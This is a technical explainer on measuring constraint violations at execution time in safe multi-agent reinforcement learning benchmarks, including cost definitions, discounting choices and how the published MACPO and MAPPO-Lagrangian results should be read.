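# Measuring constraint violations at execution time in safe multi-agent reinforcement learning benchmarks

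## What is a constraint violation at execution time?

Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-making programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to carry out a task together while keeping unsafe events under a limit. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) name drone swarms, coordinated robots and groups of self-driving vehicles among its intended uses. Researchers mostly train and test these teams in simulators, where benchmark suites record unsafe events as a number called the cost.

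Execution is the phase after training, when the agents act with fixed policies. A constraint violation at execution time occurs when the trained team's expected cost, under the conditions it meets during execution, exceeds the limit its designers set. Those conditions may match the ones in training, or they may include a new partner, a noisy sensor or a dead motor. A cost measured during training does not by itself account for these changes.

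### A robot with four agents

One example is a simulated four-legged robot that must run along a corridor without coming too near the walls. Its body is the standard Ant, which *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) describes as a torso with four legs and two actuators (motors) in each leg. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba et al., 2021) added walls to a version of the Ant in which separate agents control separate parts of the body. In the Safe 4x2-Ant variant, four agents control two joints each, so each agent can be thought of as controlling one leg.

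At every time step, each agent receives an observation, such as the angles and speeds of its joints, and chooses how hard to drive its two motors. It chooses using its policy, a neural network that turns observations into probabilities over actions. The environment then returns a reward and a cost. All four agents share the reward, which here mostly measures progress along the corridor. The cost is 1 if the torso is too close to a wall or the robot has toppled, and 0 otherwise.

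Instead of using a separate cost, a designer could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step, but would then have to guess in advance how much progress one unsafe step is worth. With a separate cost, the designer sets a limit on unsafe behaviour, and the learning algorithm adjusts how heavily to weigh the cost against the reward.

Training usually also involves a critic, a network that estimates how much reward or cost the team will collect from a given situation onwards. It does not choose actions. The learning algorithm uses the critic's estimates to work out which actions turned out better than expected.

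### The constrained Markov game

Gu and colleagues state the problem as a constrained Markov game. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present actions. The model has a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probabilities of each next state, a distribution of starting states and a shared reward function. Each agent also has one or more cost functions, and each cost function has a limit. The team tries to make its expected total reward as large as possible while satisfying, for every agent i and every one of its costs,

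J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜⁱ) ] ≤ c

Here π is the joint policy, which combines the policies of all four legs, sₜ is the state at step t, aₜⁱ is agent i's action, and c is the cost limit. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later costs count less. A joint policy is feasible if it satisfies all these inequalities.

Discounting can greatly affect how one interprets J_C. With γ = 0.99, the value in Gronauer's experiments, an unsafe event at the 500th step weighs less than 0.7% as much as one at the start. Gronauer writes the constraint itself as the undiscounted sum of costs over a fixed-length episode, and the worked example below does the same.

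The E stands for an average over everything random in a run: where the robot starts, which actions the four policies draw, and the dynamics, meaning how the simulated physics turns a state and a set of actions into the next state. If any of these changes, J_C changes too, even though no agent has learned or forgotten anything. The formula has no separate symbol for sensor noise because Gu and colleagues write each policy as a function of the full state. In their algorithms, however, each agent's network takes only that agent's own observation, so a noisy sensor affects J_C through the policies, by changing which actions the legs draw in a given state.

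Each limit applies to a single agent, but whether that agent stays within it also depends on what the other agents do. In this formulation, an agent's cost at each step depends on the state and its own action, and the other agents' actions affect its later costs by changing the next state. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light. The other cars may be in no immediate danger of hitting pedestrians, but the resulting traffic can create hazards soon after. The coupling is tighter in the robot, because a leg that pushes too hard moves the torso that all four legs share.

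An upper limit on an average also permits some bad episodes if enough good ones offset them. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists other kinds of constraint, including a limit on the average cost per step and a requirement that the total cost stay under a limit with at least a stated probability. A stricter constraint is a bound that must hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues call this kind challenging for learning, and engineers often enforce it with an external safety filter. Researchers most often limit the expected total cost, and "the constraint" refers to that limit from here on.

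### What remains after training

Most cooperative methods train agents using more information than the agents will have at execution. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution. Amato (2024) writes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the idea. He takes it to cover any information or coordination during learning that is unavailable at execution. Training typically runs in a simulator because a simulator can supply the central information (*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

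In the common actor-critic form, each agent has its own policy network (the actor), and a central critic takes in either the whole team's observations and actions or the full state. One round of learning for the robot goes roughly like this. Each of the four legs acts on its own observation, and the simulator returns the shared reward and the next situation. The algorithm adds that reward to the critic's discounted estimate for the new situation. It then compares the sum with the critic's estimate for the old situation and uses the difference to correct the critic. Finally, it adjusts each leg's network to make actions with good outcomes for the team more likely. Safe methods also need estimates of cost, and Gu and colleagues train a set of cost critics for each agent alongside one global reward critic.

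Two of their algorithms appear often in this field. MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation) updates the agents one after another. Each update tries to maximise the estimated gain in reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. MACPO is a hard-constraint method. A line search shrinks any step that breaks the constraint on the sampled data, and if the policy still exceeds the limit, a recovery step tries only to lower the cost.

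MAPPO-Lagrangian builds on MAPPO, a multi-agent form of the algorithm proximal policy optimisation. It turns the constraint into a penalty by multiplying the estimated cost by a weight and subtracting the result from the estimated reward. The weight is a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the team is over its limit and falls while the team is under it. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret such a multiplier as the "price" of a violation.

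All of these components, including the critic and the Lagrange multiplier, are used only in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as "removed or ignored at execution time", and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a critic may use central information because the policies do not rely on the critic at execution time. Each leg then acts using its own observations and its own network, whose weights are now fixed. It cannot access the full state or the other legs' observations, and it has no estimate of future cost. A physical robot may also lack the cost signal, since the simulator computes it from the exact distance to the wall, which the robot may be unable to measure.

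Keeping the critic would help less than one might expect. Amato explains that a central critic estimates the value of the current set of decentralised policies. A cost critic kept from training therefore estimates the cost of acting with the old partners, even after a different policy takes control of one of the legs.

Amato recommends policies that use an agent's whole history of observations, because policies that use only the latest one can be arbitrarily worse when agents see only part of the state. The actors in MACPO's pseudocode use only the current observation. An agent controlling a robot's leg with such a policy has no record of the last few seconds, which might show that its partner is unfamiliar.

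### Three questions about safety

Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as high performance while satisfying the constraints "during training and deployment". That phrase covers several questions, and a good answer to one of them is weak evidence on the others:

1. How much cost does the team incur while it is still learning?
2. How much cost does the finished team incur under the conditions in which it trained?
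3. How much cost does the finished team incur after those conditions change?

Violations during training matter most for a machine that learns in the physical world, where a mistake can break the robot. Gronauer deliberately excludes them from his evaluation. He argues that failure in a simulator does no harm, and that engineers need a policy that is safe when it is transferred to the real system. He distinguishes safe exploration, which concerns violations during training, from safety at convergence, which requires the agent to satisfy the constraints only at the end. In his experiments, he trains a policy for a fixed number of rounds, turns off the random noise used for exploration, and only then measures reward and cost.

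This is a reasonable way to answer the second question, but the motive for it comes from the third. Moving to a physical robot changes the conditions, whereas the measurement uses the same simulator as the training.

The second question still needs a separate answer, because a finished policy can exceed its limit even when conditions have not changed. Gronauer's single-agent results include several such cases. A trust-region method with a Lagrange multiplier ended at 1.35 times the limit on a task in which a car collects apples and avoids bombs. Another multiplier method, primal-dual optimisation, ended at 5.72 times the limit on a task in which a drone flies between two boundaries. These were the smallest violations that a search over training settings found for those methods on those tasks.

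The boundary between the second and third questions depends on what the training included. Gronauer's environments reshuffle the obstacles at the start of each episode, partly so that agents do not overfit to a single layout. A new layout from the same shuffle is therefore still a training condition, while an obstacle somewhere the shuffle never puts one is a change. Likewise, sensor noise is not a change for a robot that trained with the same level of noise. Anyone who claims to have tested the third question has to describe the training conditions.

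### The execution-time gap

A simple measure for the third question is to freeze the trained policies, change one stated condition d, and subtract:

G(d) = J_C(π; condition d) − J_C(π; training conditions)

This difference is the execution-time gap. The description of d should be exact enough for someone else to repeat the test, for example "the left hind leg runs a policy from a separate training run" or "every joint reading carries a random error of up to 5%". When d replaces a partner, the frozen part of π is the remaining agents' policies, and the new partner is part of d. Both terms need the same cost function, episode length and discounting, or the difference will mix the effect of d with a change in how cost is measured. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the same subtraction to measure how much an attack on the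 agents' observations adds to the team's cost.

In a hypothetical example, the robot's limit is an average of 10 unsafe steps per episode. Under training conditions, 90 of 100 episodes have no unsafe steps, and in each of the other 10 the robot spends 60 steps too close to a wall. The average is 6, which is 4 below the limit. Replacing one hind leg's policy with one from a separate training run makes the robot veer off more often, so that 25 of 100 episodes contain 60 unsafe steps each and the other 75 contain none. The average is now 15, which is 5 above the limit, and the gap is G(d) = 15 − 6 = 9.

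The average doesn't show how often an episode has many unsafe steps. If we define the violation rate as the share of episodes with more than 10 unsafe steps, it rises from 10% to 25%. The team with the 10% rate satisfied its constraint.

The size of the gap does not show whether a team stays within its limit. A second team whose average cost rises from 1 to 9 has a gap of 8, almost as large, but remains within the limit of 10. A third team whose average cost rises from 12 to 13 has a gap of only 1 but exceeds the limit both times. Readers therefore need both average costs and the limit. They also need the reward, because a negative gap can have an undesirable cause. For example, a robot that loses a motor and stands still in the middle of the corridor collects no cost but makes no progress.

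## How do the benchmark suites define and count cost?

Every cost figure depends on which steps the benchmark suite's designers count as unsafe and how the algorithm's designers add those steps up before comparing the total with the limit. In the four suites below, most tasks assign a cost of 1 to a step if the robot breaks a simple rule about position or speed, and 0 otherwise. The methods of adding up these costs vary more, so the same episode can be far below a limit under one method and far above it under another.

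### Walls and moving bombs

Gu and colleagues built Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo by adding obstacles and a cost to Multi-Agent MuJoCo, an older suite in which several agents share control of a body simulated in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They kept the older suite's bodies, physics and reward.

In the Ant tasks, the corridor is 10 m wide and its walls fold at 30 degrees. The robot incurs a cost when its torso is less than 1.8 m from a wall or when it topples. Toppling is defined as a torso height outside the range 0.2 to 1.0, so a high leap also counts. ManyAgent Ant, a longer robot made of linked Ant bodies, follows the same rule between two walls 9 m apart, which leaves a strip 5.4 m wide where its torso avoids the wall cost. A second version of that task has folded walls and a corridor 12 m wide.

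HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner with six joints that moves in a vertical plane. The corridor walls restrict its movement but add no cost. Bombs move inside the corridor, and a step has a cost of 1 when the torso is less than 9 m from a bomb. Coupled HalfCheetah applies the same rule to two runners joined by an elastic tendon, according to a copy of the older suite's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The printed cost formula includes only one torso position, so it is unclear whether one runner or both must stay at least 9 m from the bombs.

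Episodes last 1,000 steps. The cost limits listed for MACPO are 0.2 for Ant, 1 for ManyAgent Ant and 5 for HalfCheetah, regardless of how many agents control the body. The version of ManyAgent Ant with folded walls has a limit of 10. Gu and colleagues do not derive these limits from any physical standard of safety, so it is hard to tell whether 5 is strict or lenient for HalfCheetah.

Descriptions of the same task also differ slightly. The original paper describes the Ant corridor as having three folding walls, while the project page for *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control*, a later version of the work, describes two walls 10 m apart. Anyone comparing costs needs to know which version of the code produced them.

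### Arms and hands

The same researchers made Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, in which several agents share control of the joints of one or two Franka robot arms. In the Lift and Stack tasks, a step incurs a cost of 1 when the gripper is within 2 cm of the table. In TwoArmPegInHole, two arms push a peg into a hole. A step incurs a cost of 1 when a signed distance between the peg and the centre of the hole is −0.11 m or lower, which Gu and colleagues treat as entering an unsafe area. They give a cost limit of 30 for this task and none for Lift or Stack.

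Their experiments use episodes of 2,000 steps, but the example settings in the code's documentation, *Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite*, stop an episode at 1,000. A team that is unsafe on 2% of its steps would have 40 unsafe steps in the longer episode and 20 in the shorter one, so it would exceed a total limit of 30 per episode only in the longer one.

Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym, the third suite from this group, simulates many copies of a task in parallel on graphics processors. In its ShadowHandOver task, one robotic hand passes an object to another. According to the *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control* page, the constraint limits the range of motion of one finger on the first hand.

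*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a fourth suite, which includes closely related hand tasks and gives the angles. In its Safety Joint task, the joint at the base of the forefinger can swing 20° to either side, and a step costs 1 when the swing exceeds 10°. The Safety Finger task adds two more joints of the same finger, which can bend from 0° to 90° but must stay between 22.5° and 67.5°. A step costs 1 whether one, two or all three joints are out of range. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Multi-Agent* documentation, the limits are there because a policy that performs well in simulation can drive a real hand hard enough to cause significant damage.

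### Speed limits and separate robots

Safety-Gymnasium also divides running robots among several agents, but it bases their cost on speed. The reward encourages the robot to run fast, but according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, every step on which its speed exceeds a threshold has a cost of 1. Ji and colleagues calculate speed from both horizontal directions for a robot that moves on a plane, and use speed along the line for one that moves along a line.

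A user can divide each body among agents in various ways, but the designers set thresholds by experiment for only eight typical combinations. The paper's multi-agent experiments use a cost limit of 25 and cover the Ant with two or four agents, the HalfCheetah with two or six, and one division each of four other bodies. The paper also describes an Ant split diagonally between two agents, but those results do not include it. Anyone studying a new division has to choose a speed threshold first, and costs measured against different thresholds refer to different speeds.

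Two other kinds of task use less uniform teams. FreightFranka is a robot arm on a wheeled base, modelled on machines in automated warehouses. One agent controls the base and another controls the arm. In one task, the robot must close a drawer while keeping a certain distance from the cabinet or pushing from the side.

In Safety-Gymnasium's *MultiGoal* task, two separate robots must each reach targets of their own colour. The middle difficulty level has eight hazard zones, and entering one incurs a cost. The hardest level has ten zones and ten vases, and touching or moving a vase also incurs a cost. The positions and headings of robots and objects vary at random, and episodes last 1,000 steps. According to the task description, the robots must also avoid hitting each other, but its table of active costs lists only hazards and vases. Evaluators should therefore check whether collisions between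 robots incur a cost.

All these tasks have a cost, but their descriptions do not include a change of conditions after training. Robust-Gymnasium's *Robust Multi-Agent Tasks* cover many of the same bodies, including the Ant with two or four agents, and let the user disturb the state, the action or the reward, but the list of tasks has no column for cost. According to Ji and colleagues, safe-control-gym, an earlier suite for single robots, allows both constraints and disturbances to a robot's inputs, states and inertia. For the teams discussed here, an evaluator would have to add disturbances to a safe suite or a cost to a robust one.

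### One torso, several agents

In the Ant task, all four legs receive the same cost because the rule depends only on the torso, so their four constraints are identical.

When every agent receives the same cost for the robot's violations, the team's cost depends on whether the evaluator averages or adds the agents' costs. If an Ant with four agents spends 20 steps too near a wall, the average is 20 and the sum is 80. Adding the costs would also make this Ant look twice as unsafe as an identical Ant with two agents. A published cost needs a note on whether it is an average or a sum.

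The shared cost also does not identify which agent caused a violation. Suppose a hind leg pushes too hard and the robot veers towards a wall. All four agents receive a cost of 1, whether the other three legs are doing exactly what they did in training or failing to correct a push they could have corrected.

The printed rule also fits the constrained Markov game imperfectly. The Ant formula depends on the torso's position at step t + 1, after all four legs have moved it, so the other legs' actions affect an agent's cost immediately, not only through later states.

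In most of the other tasks, too, a violation is hard to attribute to one agent. A gripper's position depends on several joints, and a peg's position relative to a hole depends on both arms. A speed limit applies to the whole running body. The finger tasks come closer to a cost for one agent, since a finger is usually bent by the agent that controls it, although pressure from the object can also bend it. With two separate robots, an evaluator can record which one entered a hazard zone, but this doesn't establish which one caused the violation, because one robot may have swerved into the zone to avoid the other.

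### What a 0/1 cost leaves out

An Ant that passes 1.79 m from a wall incurs the same cost as one scraping along it, because the cost in this task marks entry into a margin around the wall. A team can therefore accumulate a high cost without touching anything. Similarly, a runner incurs a cost of 1 per step whether it exceeds its speed limit by 1% or by 50%.

Different events can also produce the same cost. A robot that has failed at its task by falling over in the middle of the corridor incurs a cost of 1 on every later step, as long as the episode continues. A robot that runs upright along the edge of the margin also incurs a cost of 1 per step, though it may be doing its task rather well.

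Ji and colleagues built their suite on Safety Gym, an older suite for single robots that by default reduces every cost to 0 or 1. They criticise this reduction. They argue that knocking a vase away at high speed should incur a higher cost than nudging it, and that an algorithm loses information when it breaks two constraints at once and receives only a single 1. But their own speed-limit tasks still use a 0/1 cost.

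A 0/1 cost is easy to interpret because its total over an episode is the number of unsafe steps, and designers do not have to decide how much worse a collision is than a near miss. But it can hide an execution-time gap. If a team barely enters the margin around a wall for 20 steps with its old partner and hits the wall for 20 steps with a new one, the cost is 20 both times and the gap is zero. Recording the smallest distance to a wall, or the highest speed, would reveal the difference without changing the training cost.

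### How much each agent observes

How much each agent observes determines what a benchmark can show about decentralised execution. If each leg's policy receives the positions and speeds of every joint, the policies still choose actions separately, but none of them has to act with missing information.

In Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a setting called agent_obsk controls what each agent observes. SourcePulse's *multiagent_mujoco by schroederdewitt*, a summary of the suite's code, says the setting bases observations on proximity, so that agents can have a local or a global view. At 0, an agent observes only its own joints, and at 1 it also observes the joints directly connected to them. The example settings copied on Ecosyste.ms use 1, as do the examples for *Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite*, whose documentation calls its tasks partially observable.

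Gu and colleagues list their learning rates, network sizes and episode lengths for Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, the suite that appears most often in this field, but they don't list an observation distance. An example setting would be weak evidence of what each agent observes, because it has an effect only if the function that assembles the observations uses it. The reliable way to check which parts of the robot go into each agent's input is to read that function in the code that produced the result.

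In Safety-Gymnasium the answer varies greatly between tasks:

- In the task where one hand throws an object to the other, Ji and colleagues give each agent's observation as 398 numbers. These cover both hands' joint positions, speeds and forces, their latest actions, and the object and its goal. The catching hand has direct information about what the throwing hand has just done.
- FreightFranka splits the joints. A single agent controlling the whole robot observes 12 joint positions, whereas with two agents the base observes three and the arm nine. The base agent also receives a record of the robot's actions with 12 entries, as many as the whole robot has joints, so it apparently still observes what the arm is doing.
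- In MultiGoal, each robot has simulated distance sensors, with 16 readings for each type of object. At the two harder levels, Safety-Gymnasium lists sensors for red targets, blue targets, hazards and vases, and none for the other robot.

MultiGoal is therefore much closer than the hand task to the usual meaning of decentralised execution. A low cost in the hand task shows that two policies can cooperate when each has nearly complete information, but it is not evidence that they could cooperate with separate sensors on separate machines.

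The observation setting also determines what a later noise test measures. An error in one joint reading reaches every agent if they all observe the whole robot, but perhaps only one or two if each observes its own part. A report of the test should give both the observation setting and the size of the error.

### One episode counted three ways

Suppose an Ant runs for 1,000 steps, numbered from 0. It spends 20 steps too close to a wall, starting at step 700, and is safe for the rest of the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.99, as in Gu and colleagues' experiments. There are at least three reasonable ways to calculate the episode's cost.

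The **episode sum** adds the costs without discounting, which gives 20.

The **discounted sum from the start** is the quantity in the formal constraint. Each unsafe step at time t counts for 0.99ᵗ, so the total is

0.99⁷⁰⁰ + 0.99⁷⁰¹ + … + 0.99⁷¹⁹ = 0.99⁷⁰⁰ × (1 − 0.99²⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 0.00088 × 18.2 ≈ 0.016

The **average cost-to-go** is the discounted cost from a state onwards, averaged over every state the robot visits in the episode. The cost-to-go is about 6.7 at step 600, rises to 18.2 at step 700, and is zero from step 720. The average over all 1,000 steps is about 2.0.

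The last figure is easy to check. An unsafe step adds 1 to the cost-to-go of the state where it happens, 0.99 to that of the state before it, 0.98 to the one before that, and so on. If the step comes late enough in the episode, these contributions add up to almost 100. Twenty such steps therefore add nearly 2,000, and dividing by 1,000 states gives about 2.0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average cost-to-go is roughly the percentage of steps that are unsafe.

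Moving the same 20 unsafe steps to the beginning of the episode changes the picture:

| When the 20 unsafe steps happen | Episode sum | Discounted sum from the start | Average cost-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 19 | 20 | 18.2 | 0.2 |
| Steps 700 to 719 | 20 | 0.016 | 2.0 |

The early violation looks more than a thousand times worse than the late one under the discounted sum, but only a tenth as bad under the average cost-to-go. Neither ranking has much to do with safety, because the robot spends the same time near the wall in both cases.

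The published algorithms compare different quantities with the cost limit. MACPO's equations use J_C, the discounted sum of costs from the start. Its pseudocode requires each update to satisfy the constraints on the sampled data but gives no formula for estimating J_C from those data. The MAPPO-Lagrangian pseudocode averages the cost critic's predictions over the sampled states, which gives an estimate of the average cost-to-go, and subtracts the limit. It then multiplies the difference by 1 − γ when it updates the Lagrange multiplier, which puts the difference on roughly the scale of a cost per step.

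The tables and plots may report a different quantity from the one in the constraint. Ji and colleagues define the constraint with a discounted sum, but their results must be undiscounted episode sums if they use the usual discount factor of 0.99. Some of their unconstrained teams have costs near 980, and at 0.99 a discounted sum of zeros and ones cannot exceed 100. The captions in Gu and colleagues' paper label the plotted quantity only as "cost". Pseudocode can also differ from the program that produced the results, so anyone reproducing them needs to check the code for both the quantity that the algorithm compares with the limit and the quantity that the plotting script uses.

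The choice makes a large difference to what the limits permit. If every episode has the same number of unsafe steps, and they do not come near the beginning, the limits allow approximately the following:

| Task | Limit | Unsafe steps per episode if the limit applies to the episode sum | Unsafe steps per episode if it applies to the average cost-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.2 | None | 2 |
| ManyAgent Ant | 1 | 1 | 10 |
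| HalfCheetah | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| TwoArmPegInHole, 2,000 steps | 30 | 30 | 600 |

The discounted sum from the start cannot be converted this way, because the number of unsafe steps it permits depends on when they occur. With a limit of 0.2, a single unsafe step in the first 160 would violate the constraint, but an Ant that was safe until step 617 and unsafe on all the remaining 383 steps would satisfy it.

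This matters particularly for the execution-time gap, because the effects of a changed condition can take time to build up. A new partner may push slightly harder than the old one, causing the robot to drift for several hundred steps before it nears a wall. If the original team had no unsafe steps and the changed team has the 20 in the example, the gap is 20 as an episode sum, 2.0 as an average cost-to-go and 0.016 as a discounted sum. An evaluator who saves the cost at every step can calculate the first and third exactly and estimate the second without the critic. If the evaluator saves only a single total for each episode, the other two measures cannot be recovered.

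## Do published cost figures describe training or execution?

A published cost can come from a team that is still learning or from a trained team tested separately. Either way, the conditions are usually those of training. Gu and colleagues plotted cost during training. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, reran the same two algorithms and reported averages from the last stretch of training. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, froze their trained teams and tested them on separate episodes. None of these researchers tested a trained team after changing a partner, a sensor or a motor.

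### The 2021 cost curves

Gu and colleagues compared MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with three algorithms that ignore cost. They used three robots from Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, divided each robot among agents in three ways, and trained with five seeds. According to their caption, both safe methods "consistently achieve zero costs" on all these tasks. For the two robot arms with a peg and a hole, they claim "almost zero" cost.

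The claim must refer to the later part of each curve, because the teams started with unsafe policies and had to learn to avoid the cost. Gu and colleagues also take the curves to show that the agents explored only within the safe region once they had found it. This describes cost during learning, and would support a claim about teams that have finished training only if they behave like teams that are still exploring.

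The settings include 32 evaluation episodes, but the description of the results does not state whether the curves come from those episodes or from training episodes, or whether the agents sampled their actions from their policies, as they do in training. The logging code behind the plots would settle both points.

Small costs are also hard to read off these plots, because each plot has to fit the algorithms that ignore cost, whose teams violate the constraints heavily. If an unconstrained team is unsafe on several hundred steps per episode, a constrained team with two or three unsafe steps looks like a flat line at zero. The limit for the Ant is 0.2, so the difference between zero and two could decide whether the team satisfies its constraint.

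The experiments did not include a changed partner, added noise or a failed agent. Gu and colleagues left tests on physical robots to future work.

### Reruns under unchanged conditions

Shmueli and Shperberg needed baselines for their own method, CA-MAMBA, which trains a team mostly inside a learned simulator. They ran MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian for 10 million steps using SafePO, the algorithm library that accompanies Safety-Gymnasium. They used that suite's speed-limit tasks, with the library's default limit of 25 and a set of much tighter limits. MACPO's costs at the end of training were:

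| Task | Limit | Mean cost | Standard deviation across runs | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two agents with four motors each | 25 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Ant, four agents with two motors each | 25 | 23.6 | 6.0 | 3 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents with three motors each | 25 | 22.0 | 4.2 | 2 |
| Ant, two agents | 0.2 | 1.21 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Ant, four agents | 1 | 3.36 | 1.02 | 3 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | 5 | 5.00 | 1.74 | 3 |

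The first three means do not contradict the 2021 claim, even though they are far from zero. All three are within the limit of 25, and an algorithm that maximises reward can gain by using most of the cost it is allowed. The tasks also differ. A robot in a corridor can often run down the middle and lose little reward by avoiding the walls, whereas a task with a speed limit directly rewards the unsafe behaviour.

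The tight limits are a closer comparison, because Shmueli and Shperberg chose them to be close to the 2021 limits. MACPO exceeded two of the three, with a cost about six times the limit on the two-agent Ant and more than three times the limit on the four-agent Ant. MAPPO-Lagrangian met all three, with mean costs of 0.13, 0.43 and 0.10. These are still speed costs, so they cannot show that the 2021 teams exceeded their limits near walls and bombs. They do show that MACPO does not achieve low cost on every task, even when nothing changes after training.

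The misses are small in absolute terms, averaging one to three unsafe steps per episode. Some of the excess might also come from the accounting, if the library's MACPO compares the limit with a different total from the one it logs.

The mean can also be below the limit when one run is above it. For three runs with standard deviation s, the highest result is at least s/√3 above the mean. It is lowest when two runs tie at a distance d above the mean and the third is 2d below it, in which case 6d² = 2s² and d = s/√3. For the Ant with four agents, the mean was 23.6 and the standard deviation was 6.0, so at least one of the three MACPO teams finished at or above 23.6 + 6.0/√3 ≈ 27, over the limit of 25. The two HalfCheetah teams must have finished at about 19 and 25.

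The same calculation applies to CA-MAMBA. After 1 million steps on the Ant with two agents, its mean cost was 17.4 with a standard deviation of 15.1, so at least one run had a cost of 26 or more. Conversely, in one HalfCheetah experiment with a limit of 5, a variant of CA-MAMBA had a mean cost of 29.1, yet two of its three runs were within the limit. A deployed team comes from a single training run, so the number of runs within the limit is at least as useful as the mean.

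Shmueli and Shperberg also adapted the algorithms to battles in the computer game StarCraft, where each agent controls one unit. The cost counts lost units and, if enemies remain at the end, normally the survivors as well. They tested 12 battles, each with a limit of zero and a looser limit. Under training conditions, only MAPPO-Lagrangian met a limit of zero within 5 million steps, and it did so in one battle. MACPO met 5 of the 12 looser limits and MAPPO-Lagrangian met 8.

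Some of the variation is due to chance. CA-MAMBA used the same fixed cost weight in four sets of three HalfCheetah runs, so the cost limit did not affect training. The settings were identical, but the mean costs of the four sets were 0.6, 2.4, 2.7 and 1.2. A difference of two unsafe steps between two published methods could easily arise by chance too.

Shmueli and Shperberg disclose that their program used the seed as a label and did not pass it to the random number generators. The CA-MAMBA runs are independent samples, but nobody can reproduce a particular run from its seed number.

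### What an average from training measures

Shmueli and Shperberg describe their final figures as the cost of a trained policy, but they also state that these are training-time statistics, with no separate evaluation. For CA-MAMBA, each run's figure is the mean cost of the episodes in the last 5,000 steps before a chosen checkpoint. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so this window holds about five episodes per run, or about 15 across three runs.

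The average over those five episodes mixes several recent versions of the team's policy. CA-MAMBA updates the agents' network after every finished episode, and four parallel workers collect the episodes. Each worker uses the weights it received when its previous episode ended, which may be several updates old. The final version of the policy may not have completed any of the five episodes.

The point at which training stops matters little if the cost has settled, but it often has not. On the two-agent Ant task with a cost limit of 25, CA-MAMBA's mean cost was 6.8 after 500,000 steps, 53.1 after 700,000 and 82.9 after 800,000. It then fell to 32.7 after 900,000 and 17.4 after 1 million. The reported cost would have been within the limit if training had stopped at 500,000 steps, but more than three times the limit if it had stopped at 800,000.

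MACPO's result depends on which checkpoint is measured. On the Ant with four agents, it had a mean cost of 0.3 and a reward of 374 after 1 million steps. After 10 million, the cost was 23.6 and the reward 1,287. The constraint is a speed limit, which a slow robot easily satisfies, and Shmueli and Shperberg attribute the early near-zero costs to policies that had not yet learned to move.

Researchers can also bias the figure by picking the checkpoint with the lowest measured cost. If they measure each checkpoint over only a few episodes, the lowest cost is likely to be partly due to luck. For a fair test, they would choose the checkpoint using one set of episodes and measure its cost on another.

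Training logs can contain errors. On a StarCraft map with ten allied units, the logged mean cost for MAPPO-Lagrangian is 10.11, though at most ten units can be lost. Shmueli and Shperberg report the value unchanged. The 1% excess hardly affects their comparison, but it would matter if the cost limit were close to zero.

None of these endpoint figures measures the total cost of learning. For that, Shmueli and Shperberg add up the excess over the limit in every training episode:

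E = Σₑ max(0, Cₑ − d)

On the two-agent Ant task, CA-MAMBA accumulated a total cost of about 23,000 over 1 million training steps, of which about 14,500 exceeded the limit of 25 per episode. If all episodes lasted 1,000 steps, the average was about 23 per episode, below the limit. The excess is still large because it counts only cost above the limit in each episode, so the safe episodes early in training do not offset the later violations. MACPO accumulated almost no excess over the same number of steps, so CA-MAMBA was less safe while learning, although both ended with a mean below 25.

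### Costs inside a learned simulator

CA-MAMBA could have reported a third kind of figure, the cost in imagined episodes. Its policies learn from these episodes, which a neural network generates by predicting the team's observations, rewards and costs. Calculating the imagined cost takes little compute, but the figure describes only the network's predictions.

Shmueli and Shperberg prove that the difference between real and imagined cost over H steps is exactly

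J_real − J_imagined = Σₜ γᵗ [B_c(t) + γB_V(t)], for t = 0 to H − 1

B_c(t) is the average error in the predicted cost of step t over the situations the real team encounters. B_V(t) is how much predicting the wrong next situation changes the predicted cost of the remaining steps. Errors of opposite sign can cancel.

In 17 of 18 runs, the imagined cost was too low. The shortfall averaged 33% of the real cost in a StarCraft battle of eight units against eight, and 35% on HalfCheetah with a limit of 25. The three HalfCheetah runs had shortfalls of 68%, 23% and 4%. In the StarCraft battle, the network's error in the cost of each step was less than 1% of the real cost, so most of the shortfall must have another source. Errors in predicting the next situation could explain it, since they tended to lower the imagined cost.

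Shmueli and Shperberg therefore report the cost of real training episodes and use it to set the weight on cost. These "real" episodes still run in the benchmark's simulator. The comparison shows how much cost can change when a policy moves from the model it learned in to the system that model imitates. Moving to a physical robot would add another such step.

### Sampled and deterministic actions

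During training, a policy usually draws its actions at random so that the agents try different things. In the transport and navigation tasks of Zheng and colleagues, each agent's network outputs a mean μ for every part of its action, and a learned standard deviation σ sets the amount of noise. The training action is

a = tanh(μ + σε)

where ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. To test a finished team, Zheng and colleagues remove the noise and use a = tanh(μ). Gronauer, likewise, switched off exploration noise before measuring his single robots.

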